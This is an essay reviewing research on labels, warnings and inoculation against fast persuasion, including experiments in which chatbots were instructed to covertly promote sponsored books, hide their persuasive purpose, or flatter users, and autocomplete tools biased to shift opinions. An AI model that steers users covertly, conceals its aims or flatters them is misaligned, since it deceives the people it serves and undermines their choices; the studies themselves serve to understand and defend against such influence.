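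People may also read a default as advice. A patient might assume that doctors chose the standard option because it suits most people. Disclosing the purpose of a default can then strengthen its influence. For example, a note that the default exists to protect the climate gives people a reason to follow it. Researchers could separate advice from inertia by telling people that a coin toss had determined the default. People who still kept it could not be treating it as a recommendation.

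How much implied advice matters probably depends on the decision. It probably mattered little in the quick choices that Zhao and colleagues studied, where defaults did not make people evaluate an option more favorably. But a 2019 meta-analysis of 58 default studies, by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, found an average effect of d = 0.68, with stronger effects where people were likely to see the default as an endorsement.

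Finally, some people keep a default because they don't care which option they get. If they don't mind cookies, knowing that a website is designed to get them to accept gives them no reason to refuse, and there may be no error to correct. Inertia is different, because it can leave people with an option they would rather not have.

Even so, people may seem indifferent because they don't know the consequences. In Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey, people generally agreed that design could influence their choices (average 1.05 on the scale from −2 to 2) but were undecided about whether manipulative design could harm them (0.00). Kugler and colleagues found that a large majority of people opted out of the sale of their personal information when they saw the option. Many people evidently have a preference once the consequences are clear on the screen.

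Information about those stakes might therefore protect people better than information about the tactic. Steffel and colleagues found that defaults had less influence when people first spelled out their reasons for preferring one option or another, which gave them something to compare the default with. This takes longer than reading a notice, and people are unlikely to do it for every cookie banner.

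## Labels that disclose an advertiser, a sponsor or an AI

Most online disclosures are a few words next to a message, such as "Sponsored" on a search result or "AI-generated" under a picture, and few ask people to give their reasons. People can read these labels in a second, and regulators hope that knowing the source will lead them to discount the message without further help.

### When a compliment becomes a tactic

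*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) sets out the usual theory of why such labels might help. In it, people bring three kinds of knowledge to a sales pitch: what they know about the topic, about the persuader and about persuasion itself. Someone trying on a jacket may take a shop assistant's compliment as an honest opinion. Once they realize that the assistant earns a commission and compliments everyone, the compliment means something different to them, and they start to think about the assistant's motives instead of the jacket. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning.

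Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested whether naming a sponsor weakens an influence that few people would suspect. Asking people how likely they are to do something can change whether they do it. Earlier experiments suggested that this effect is mostly automatic, so it counts as fast influence even if the behavior comes later. In one of the paper's experiments, 191 students filled in a short booklet and, about ten minutes later, chose between cookies and rice cakes in another room. Among students whose booklet did not mention food, 83% took cookies, compared with 37% of those whose booklet asked how likely they were to eat fatty foods in the next week. When a small line under that question named the "Organic Food Growers of America" as its sponsor, 78% took cookies, so the line removed nearly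 all of the question's effect.

Disclosing the sponsor did not protect students who had to count their own blinks while they read and answered. Only 40% of them took cookies. In a separate test with 28 students, those who counted blinks picked the sponsor's name from a list about as often as the others did (79% versus 86%). Distracted students may therefore have read the name without working out why it mattered.

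The two groups that saw the sponsor's name had only 23 and 38 students, and one of the other results looks too strong. Students who were asked about flossing reported flossing ten times in the following week, compared with about six times for students who were not asked and fewer than two for those whose question came from an association of dental manufacturers. If this reversal is real, the last group overcorrected and flossed less than if they had not been asked at all. Verwijmeren and colleagues, by contrast, found that a memory task did not weaken the effect of their warning about subliminal brand names, though their groups were small too.

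Attention is also not enough if people don't want to resist, since a shopper may know exactly why the assistant is being nice and still want the jacket.

### What a "Sponsored" label changes

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on labels for advertising that looks like something else, such as product placements in films and paid posts by bloggers. It reports correlations between the presence of a label and people's responses. The last column of the table converts these to d, assuming that half the people saw a label.

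| Response | Correlation with label | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.257 | 0.53 |
| Finding the message or source credible | −0.132 | −0.27 |
| Liking the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 |
| Intending to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.05 |

Labels therefore help people recognize advertising much more than resist it. The last row covers only intentions, and behavior usually changes less than intentions do.

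Labels that included the word "advertising" correlated more strongly with recognition (0.42) than other labels did (0.20). Timing seems to matter even more than wording. Labels that appeared after the content lowered people's opinion of the brand substantially (−0.35), while earlier ones hardly did (−0.05). Perhaps people correct a judgment better if they learn of the influence just before giving it, or perhaps they resent finding out late. However, a late label can't help someone who has already bought the product. These comparisons are also mostly between different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

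Labels can also help the advertiser. Eisend and colleagues found that people who recognized content as advertising remembered the brand better but did not like it less. They liked it less if they also understood that someone was trying to persuade them. These findings come from a statistical model based on correlations between responses, so they do not establish what caused what, but they suggest that a label should disclose the intent to persuade as well as the sponsor.

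Many people never see the label. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016) reviewed 21 studies in *Informing Consumers about “Hidden” Advertising* and found that awareness of disclosures was "rather low". They recommend showing a disclosure for at least three seconds, longer than many people spend on a post as they scroll. In 2016, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tracked the eyes of 60 people reading a paid article on a news page. About 90% looked at the label when it was in the middle of the article, 60% when it was at the bottom and 40% when it was at the top, where publishers often put it. In a related experiment with 242 people, fewer than one in ten recognized such an article as advertising.

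### A chatbot that recommends sponsored books

A reader who spots the label on a paid article can skip it, but a chatbot can advertise while answering a user's questions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well this kind of advertising works and whether a label helps in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*.

Researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to persuade people to choose them. In one persuasive version, participants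 saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label. In another, the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing.

Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

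| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuading | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuading, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, persuading and hiding it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices compared with the search page. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but people still chose a sponsored book twice as often as they would by chance (20%), and few could tell which books the chatbot had promoted.

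The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. They may have helped modestly, but the persuading chatbot had raised sponsored choices by about 41 points above chance, so even a reduction of 15.2 points would leave nearly two thirds of that increase. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others because the groups with and without labels took part about two weeks apart.

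In the labelled group, 60% of participants reported no bias, even though they had received a warning and seen the labels. Some may have thought that openly declared promotion doesn't count as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored without connecting the sponsorship to what the chatbot was telling them.

The labels may also have been in the wrong place. The chatbots praised sponsored books, but they also added caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Conversations with more of this downplaying were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, though the researchers did not vary the tactics separately. Readers who see a label on a sponsored book have reason to be careful about praise for it, but no warning that the chatbot may be underselling the unlabelled books.

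Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuading versions, including the one with labels. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. People may also have had little reason to resist, because the sponsored books were chosen at random from lists of popular titles and being steered toward one probably did them little harm.

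The whole session typically took about 11 minutes. People had time to deliberate, but they had to do so with information from the chatbot.

### Naming the AI

Some labels disclose only that an AI wrote the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

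The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. This effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 1.7 points. About 95% of those who saw the label accepted that an AI was the author, so few had overlooked or disbelieved it. Only 31% of the participants without a label thought that an AI had written the text, so the label gave many people new information.

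However, the label gave them no reason to distrust the argument. It described the AI as an expert, and an AI has no obvious stake in whether colleges pay athletes. The quality of the evidence also didn't depend on who had written the text. *Effects of different sponsorship disclosure message types* (2020) found a similar pattern in product reviews. Readers considered a review as acceptable as an unlabelled one if the reviewer disclosed receiving the product for free, but had less trust in reviewers who disclosed a payment or a sales commission.

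An AI label matters more when a message's credibility depends on its origin. For example, a photograph is evidence that something happened only if a camera took it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in social media posts. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations but had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

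Some studies seem to contradict Gallegos and colleagues because they measured a different outcome. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they believed an AI had written them. But someone can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their mind because of it. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), disclosure often changes how people evaluate AI-generated content more readily than it changes what they select or share.

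### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared telling users that content is AI-generated with also telling them the chatbot's purpose. In July 2026, just before an EU duty to identify chatbots took effect, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence, and was instructed not to reveal that its purpose was to persuade. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a banner identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same card and banner, but the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its purpose.

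Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when people had also read the instructions. The instructions roughly halved the influence. After adjustment for the policy, the difference from the AI label alone was 6.8 points (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

The AI label probably failed for a different reason here than in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Most chatbot users learn nothing new from a plain banner of this kind, which Ibrahim and colleagues also tested on flattering advice.

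People who had read the instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no disclosure, and they reported arguing more in their heads against what the chatbot told them than those who had seen only the AI label. Friestad and Wright would expect this from people who had come to see a helpful explanation as a persuasion tactic. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after the change in attitudes, so they can't establish that one caused the other. Some participants may also have reported less attitude change than they felt because they didn't want to admit that a tactic they had just read about had worked on them.

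This disclosure worked much better than the warning about sponsored books, possibly for two reasons. It revealed more, including that the chatbot had been instructed to deceive, which may have given people a stronger motive to resist. People were also better able to correct for the chatbot's influence, because they had stated their opinion of the policy before the conversation and knew which way the chatbot would push, so they could stay close to their original opinion. People choosing among unfamiliar books had no earlier choice to return to. These explanations are untested, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the card mattered.

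The conversations lasted two to six turns, and people could read the card before they began. The experiment shows that disclosure can support deliberation, but it doesn't show that people would have time to use the information when an app gives them only seconds to decide. The benefit might also fade once such cards become as familiar as cookie banners. And since the chatbot relied on facts and evidence, some of what people resisted may have been true.

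### How persuaders respond to disclosure

Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person giving the advice. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Other students, who could look more closely, advised them. When advisers earned money for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for higher estimates, they suggested about $20 if this incentive was undisclosed and about $24 if it was disclosed. Students who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who had not been told.

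Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and they may feel free to give biased advice once people have had fair warning.

Clients can also feel pressured to follow advice they distrust. In experiments that Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain published in 2013, people chose between two prize draws after hearing from an adviser who would earn a bonus if they picked the clearly worse one. Those who learned of this conflict of interest from the adviser trusted the advice less but followed it more often. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest, and some people felt they should help the adviser earn the bonus. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

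Chatbot users may feel such embarrassment too, since many of the people who tried to leave a companion app politely explained themselves to it. A notice from the phone or browser might therefore work better than one from the chatbot. Letting users reconsider a purchase after they close the conversation might also help.

Chatbots can respond to disclosure even if they don't feel licensed to exaggerate. In the labelled version of the book experiment, they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out any such response by not telling the chatbot which disclosure a user had seen. A real campaign would know, and it could adjust the chatbot until it persuaded informed users too. Their result may therefore overstate how well the same card would protect users outside an experiment.

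Disclosure has worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to reject it, and so gave less biased advice. A company that had to disclose selling recommendations might likewise decide not to sell them if it expected enough people to object. Users would then benefit even if they never read a label.

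## Warnings that an AI is biased, flattering or showing a fake

A "Sponsored" label only discloses a fact, while a warning tells people that a message or system may mislead, flatter or harm. Recent studies have tested such warnings against several kinds of AI influence. Each compared people who read a warning with people who did not. Exposure ranged from a few seconds per judgment to a conversation of several minutes. Warnings did not detectably reduce the influence of a biased writing tool and did little, if anything, against a flattering chatbot. They worked better against fake videos and a chatbot that argued about economics. Results were mixed for an AI that made mistakes in a medical task.

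### Suggestions that arrive while people write

The Cornell study of biased autocomplete, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in March 2026, consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from the language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor the tests, and could press tab to accept them. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

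On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so learning new arguments does not fully explain the shift. Roughly 30% of the writers used none of the suggested text, and their views shifted too.

The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and weeks later had them write about the issue. They told some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and others just afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who weren't told.

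The bias in the suggestions was hard to notice. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received them called them "reasonable and balanced". When one participant typed "In my view", the tool proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This is an ordinary argument that a careful reader has no reason to reject. A writer who checks each suggestion for errors won't find the bias, because it lies in the arguments that the tool never suggests.

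The wording of the warning is less clear. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had warned people the AI would be biased. Science News likens the warning to the disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Neither account mentions telling people which side the tool favored, so a warning that named the side might have worked better. The press reports also give no margin of error for the warned groups, so it is hard to know how large a benefit the experiment could have missed.

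*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason for the failure. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated autocomplete tool, then interviewed them while replaying the session. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then judged whether they agreed with the suggestion and thought less about their own ideas. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. In logs of 1,291 writing sessions, people who had seen a suggestion on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that the writers had accepted directly. A warned writer may therefore examine every suggestion closely and still be influenced in which topics they write about.

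Warning people after they have written their essays comes too late to change what they wrote. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have adjusted their opinions to match their essays, inferred their opinions from what they had written, or had the tool's arguments fresher in mind. The experiments were not designed to distinguish these explanations. She wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to the biased suggestions as people read them.

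### Flattery that people see through

The flattery warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but the evidence on whether they reduced its influence is less conclusive. The table gives the benefit of each of the three warning banners over no banner as d, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. Positive numbers mean the banner helped.

| Banner | Less convinced of being right | More willing to make amends |
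|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| It may flatter you | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| It may flatter you, which does harm | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The researchers had planned to conclude that a banner had no meaningful effect only if its whole interval lay below 0.15, the smallest benefit they considered meaningful. Only two of the six intervals clearly do, both for making amends. So the two warnings about flattery may have made people slightly less sure of themselves, but the experiment was too small to tell.

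It is also unclear how much of the flattery's influence such a benefit would remove, because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot and none talked to a more neutral one for comparison. The warnings did make people say they were less likely to use the chatbot again (d = 0.15 and 0.11). If they acted on that, a warning could protect them by keeping them away from the chatbot, even if it did nothing during the conversation.

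Ibrahim and colleagues compare their result with research on flattery between people. In experiments that Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta published in 2010, people received compliments from a store that obviously wanted their business. When they gave a considered opinion of the store, they discounted the compliments. But their favorable first reaction persisted and influenced their later behavior more than the considered opinion did.

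Something similar may happen with chatbots, since people felt as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them. However, Chan and Sengupta studied what people thought of the flatterer, whereas the chatbot's flattery affected what people thought of their own conduct. People who learn that a chatbot would have agreed with them "even when you are wrong" still don't know whether they were wrong. They can conclude that it is a flatterer and still believe its account of the quarrel, particularly if it gave good reasons.

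### Confessions that never happened

It is easier to work out how to correct for a fake video, because people can ignore the whole thing. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people do this. They made a one-minute deepfake, a realistic fake produced with AI, in which one actor's face replaced another's. In the video, a fictional local official named John Carter appears to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some viewers first read that the video had been "identified and flagged" as a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

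In the first experiment, 175 people rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with "impossible to say" in the middle. Those who had seen the fake video and been warned that it was fake averaged 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. They also rated Carter as less suitable for public office, so the video damaged his reputation despite the warning.

A second experiment, with 275 people, measured how much the warning helped. The average guilt rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among people who saw the fake video without a warning, and 0.62 among those who received the warning, which removed about 60% of the video's influence. A general warning that deepfakes exist lowered the rating almost as much, to 0.73, but didn't make viewers more likely to call the video fake. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so one warning may still be considerably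 better than the other.

Warnings also reduced belief in a real video of the same scene. The guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who had read that deepfakes exist, and to 1.29 among those who had been falsely told that the video was a deepfake. For this reason, Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings about deepfakes. Either kind of warning could help a corrupt official who wants people to doubt a genuine recording.

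In the third experiment, 223 people saw a fake two-minute video in which a vegan influencer seems to confess to eating meat. Of those warned about the fake, 56% still believed the story because of the video, compared with 88% of those not warned.

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was fake, yet 28 of those 52 concluded from what they had seen in it that Carter was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky describe these viewers as knowing that the video was fake, but the researchers counted "maybe" as agreement. A viewer who thought the confession was only possibly fake could reasonably give it some weight. Viewers may also have treated the video as a clue in a story, because Carter was fictional. Nothing in their written explanations suggested this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

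*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main result in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a fake podcast clip of about 54 seconds in which a woman names a politician as the driver. A warning that the clip was probably fake lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but these were still higher than the ratings from people who had only read about the accident.

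In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The fraud introduction also lowered the guilt ratings. But together with the warning, it removed only about half of the influence the clip had with the doctor introduction and no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept relying on the accusation because they had no other explanation of who was driving. The warning's wording may also have contributed, since it described the content only as "likely to be false".

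### A chatbot accused of taking sides

People may try harder to resist if they think an AI is working against them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans. Over three rounds, participants talked with GPT-4.1 about a common economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade people, truthfully, of the view most academic economists hold.

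A quarter of the participants received no warning. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political side they opposed. The researchers strengthened this message for half of that last group by adding facts that linked Sam Altman, the head of the company behind ChatGPT, to the opposing party, and a photograph of him with one of its politicians. The facts and photographs were real but differed for Democrats and Republicans.

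Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The partisan warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28% (the confidence interval for the second figure is 16% to 40%). Both reduced persuasion significantly more than the general warning about bias did. Among people who had held their misconception strongly, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger partisan warning.

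Information about the chatbot seems to have helped people resist by leading them to deliberate. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare pairs of conversation transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read a chatbot's secret instructions also reported arguing against it more.

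But deliberating more did not bring these participants closer to the experts' view. The chatbot was arguing for the consensus among economists, so people who resisted it mostly kept a misconception. The warning also reduced their general trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to let one challenge their opinions again. A warning can therefore make people harder to persuade, but the experiment does not show that it helps them tell good arguments from bad ones.

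### Mistakes that people could check

The fastest judgments came in a simulated medical task where people could check the AI's advice against a picture. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked people to imagine they were doctors and classify tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, an AI's recommendation appeared next to each picture. The AI was wrong about all ten samples with a certain mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light, and right about the rest. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI's recommendations. In the two experiments for which the researchers report a duration, people spent less than nine seconds per sample on average.

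An earlier paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), introduced this task to study whether people follow such an AI and repeat its mistakes after it is gone. The new experiments added warnings. The table shows how often people, while working with the AI, misclassified the samples it got wrong. The averages for the second experiment combine two versions of the task.

| Experiment | No warning | Warning |
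|---|---|---|
| 175 students, told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 29% | 13% |
| 198 people, told that AI can be biased and make mistakes | 30% | 17% |
| 243 people, same general warning | 35% | 32% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments. The third repeated the second with an extra group, and this time the warnings made a small difference that was not statistically significant. The extra group never saw the AI's advice and misclassified only 4% of these samples, so the task was easy, but people who had been warned still followed the AI's wrong advice about a quarter of the time.

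After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, error rates on the same kind of sample were 24% for unwarned people, 15% for warned people, and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than those who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker than that conclusion suggests.

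In the first experiment, a third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which also means that 20% were wrong. This group misclassified 20% of the critical samples. Vicente and Matute think that mentioning the errors makes people more watchful, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

Knowing how often the AI failed was not enough to keep students from following its mistakes. In the first experiment, students who received no warning estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true figure of 17% than the warned students' estimate of 27%. Yet the unwarned students had followed its mistakes more often. If the warning helped, it probably did so by prompting students to look at the picture before accepting the advice. The warning did not make students noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right, so they were not simply rejecting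 its advice.

### Why some warnings worked better

Each warning gave people different parts of what they need to correct for an influence. The next table compares the warnings, together with the disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested. "Direction" means people could learn from the warning which way the AI would push them, and "motive" means it gave them a particular reason to resist.

| What people learned | Direction | Motive | Something to check against | Reduction in influence |
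|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete is biased | Apparently not | No | Their earlier opinion | None detected |
| Chatbot flatters | Yes | In one version | Nothing | Small at most |
| Video is fake | Yes | No | Nothing | About 60% |
| Chatbot is biased against their party | Yes | Yes | Their earlier opinion | 23% to 28% |
| Chatbot has secret orders to persuade | Yes | Yes | Their earlier opinion | About half |
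| Medical AI makes mistakes | No | No | The picture | 9% to 55% fewer errors |

The percentages in the last column measure different outcomes, so they are not a ranking. None of the three features accounts for all of the results in the table.

People don't need to know the direction of an AI's bias for a warning to help, and knowing it is not always enough. The medical warnings did not identify which samples the AI got wrong, but they helped in two experiments out of three. The flattery warnings named a direction but hardly helped, much like the warnings in Wilson and colleagues' anchoring experiment. The best evidence for naming a direction comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, whose partisan warnings worked better than their general one. But the general warning also mentioned efforts to make the AI balanced, which may have reassured people, and the partisan ones gave people an opponent to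 argue with.

Participants may not have used the direction of the chatbot's bias to correct their views. Some held a misconception that their own party tends to reject, such as Republicans who supported rent control. If they had considered the direction of the bias, a warning that the chatbot favored the Democrats would have made them easier to persuade, because criticism of rent control is more believable from a source expected to support it. But the partisan warnings still reduced persuasion when the researchers accounted for whether the misconception fit the participant's party. This suggests that people responded mainly to the idea that the chatbot sided with the other party.

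Motive therefore seems to matter in political arguments, and it may help explain why warnings do little against flattery, since few people want to argue with someone who agrees with them. The banner that mentioned harm to relationships was meant to give users a motive, but it worked no better than the one that didn't. Perhaps a general statement about harm seemed irrelevant to people who believed they had been treated badly. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that users may accept that the warning applies to other people but doubt that it applies to them.

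Having a standard to check against might help people who are already motivated. Spearing and colleagues describe a study in which a warning that AI can make mistakes did not by itself protect readers from a misleading AI-written article. The warning did make a later correction, which told readers what to believe instead, more effective, and the two together eliminated the article's influence. Knowledge of the United Nations probably protected students from the influence of an arbitrary number in a similar way. But the third medical experiment shows that people may not use a standard even when it is available.

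Warnings may also work better when people can easily separate the influence from their own thinking. A video is a distinct piece of evidence, and someone who learns that it is fake can try to disregard it. By the time a writer has finished an essay with autocomplete, the tool's ideas have become part of their own argument. A flattering chatbot similarly helps people tell their own version of events. This would explain why a simple warning removed more than half of a fake confession's influence but had no detectable effect on the influence of biased suggestions.

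These explanations remain tentative because the warnings and tasks differed in many ways. A direct test would use a single biased system and change one feature at a time. Researchers could tell some writers that an autocomplete tool is biased, others that it is biased against the death penalty, and a third group that a campaign against the death penalty paid for it. Half of each group could write down their opinion and reasons just before using the tool. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after noting his own thoughts. In the second autocomplete experiment, people had given their opinions weeks earlier and may not have remembered them.

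For flattery, researchers could add a neutral chatbot and let some participants read the other person's account of the quarrel. The partisan warning needs a test with a chatbot that argues for a misconception, to see whether the warning makes people resist false arguments as much as true ones. None of these experiments compared people who had a deadline with people who had unlimited time. The medical task would suit that comparison best, because checking a picture takes only a few seconds and researchers could see whether a warning still helps when people have only one second.

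## Training people in advance: inoculation, phishing drills and if-then plans

A user who has one second to check a picture has no time to learn how an AI might mislead them, but they could have learned it beforehand. Training can explain a tactic before people meet it, or have them prepare a response that they can later give quickly. Both approaches might help against fast influence where a last-minute warning can't, provided that people remember the training and notice when to use it.

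### Weak attacks on toothbrushing

Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened manipulation, or explaining a tactic to them, so they can resist stronger versions later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He studied beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He reasoned that people who have never heard such a belief attacked have had no practice defending it.

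In a 1961 experiment by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, students prepared defenses of such beliefs and read strong attacks on them two days later. On a 15-point scale, their agreement averaged 12.6 for beliefs that nobody had attacked and 6.6 for beliefs attacked without any preparation. Preparing arguments in favor of a belief hardly helped (7.4). When students had instead refuted weak objections to it, their agreement after the attack was 10.3, which means the preparation prevented about 60% of the drop.

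In the classical explanation of inoculation, people feel threatened when they learn that someone may attack their belief, which motivates them to defend it. The weak attack shows them what to expect, and refuting it gives them practice in arguing back. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the results of 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculated people resisted later persuasion better than people who had received no message (d = 0.43) and better than people who had only read arguments for their own view (d = 0.22). But Banas and Rains found no significant link between how threatened people felt and how well they resisted. Much of this research used arguments that people could think over, so it is weak evidence about fast influence.

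Newer versions of inoculation mostly teach tactics, because one tactic can turn up in many messages. In the browser game Bad News, players learn six common tactics by using them to spread exaggerated misinformation on a simulated social network. Researchers have also made short videos that each explain one tactic, such as using emotional language to mislead. More than 5 million YouTube users in the United States have seen such videos as advertisements, according to *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025).

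### Better judgment or general distrust

People who have played an inoculation game rate misleading posts as less reliable. This could mean that they have become better at spotting misinformation, or that they now distrust everything. To find out which, researchers have to show them true headlines as well.

Suppose people see 100 false headlines and 100 true ones and say which are false. The hit rate is the share of false headlines they call false, and the false alarm rate is the share of true headlines they call false. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways training could raise the hit rate from 60% to 75%.

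| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct overall | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 65% | 0.8 |
| After training, if people only become more distrustful | 75% | 46% | 64.5% | 0.8 |
| After training, if people discriminate better | 75% | 17% | 79% | 1.6 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell true headlines from false ones. It is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Before training, the hit rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 30%, so sensitivity is 0.25 − (−0.52), or about 0.8. A study that showed only false headlines would find the same improvement in both cases.

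General distrust does more harm when false posts are rare. In a feed of 1,000 posts, 50 of them false, the distrustful reader in the table would catch about 8 more false posts than before training but wrongly reject about 150 more true ones.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation games help people tell true headlines from fake ones or make them more suspicious of both. In *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023), Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed earlier experiments. When the true and fake headlines were comparable, Bad News and a similar game called Go Viral! did not make players better at telling them apart. Players called more headlines of both kinds false. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a second study that found the same a year later, using new data.

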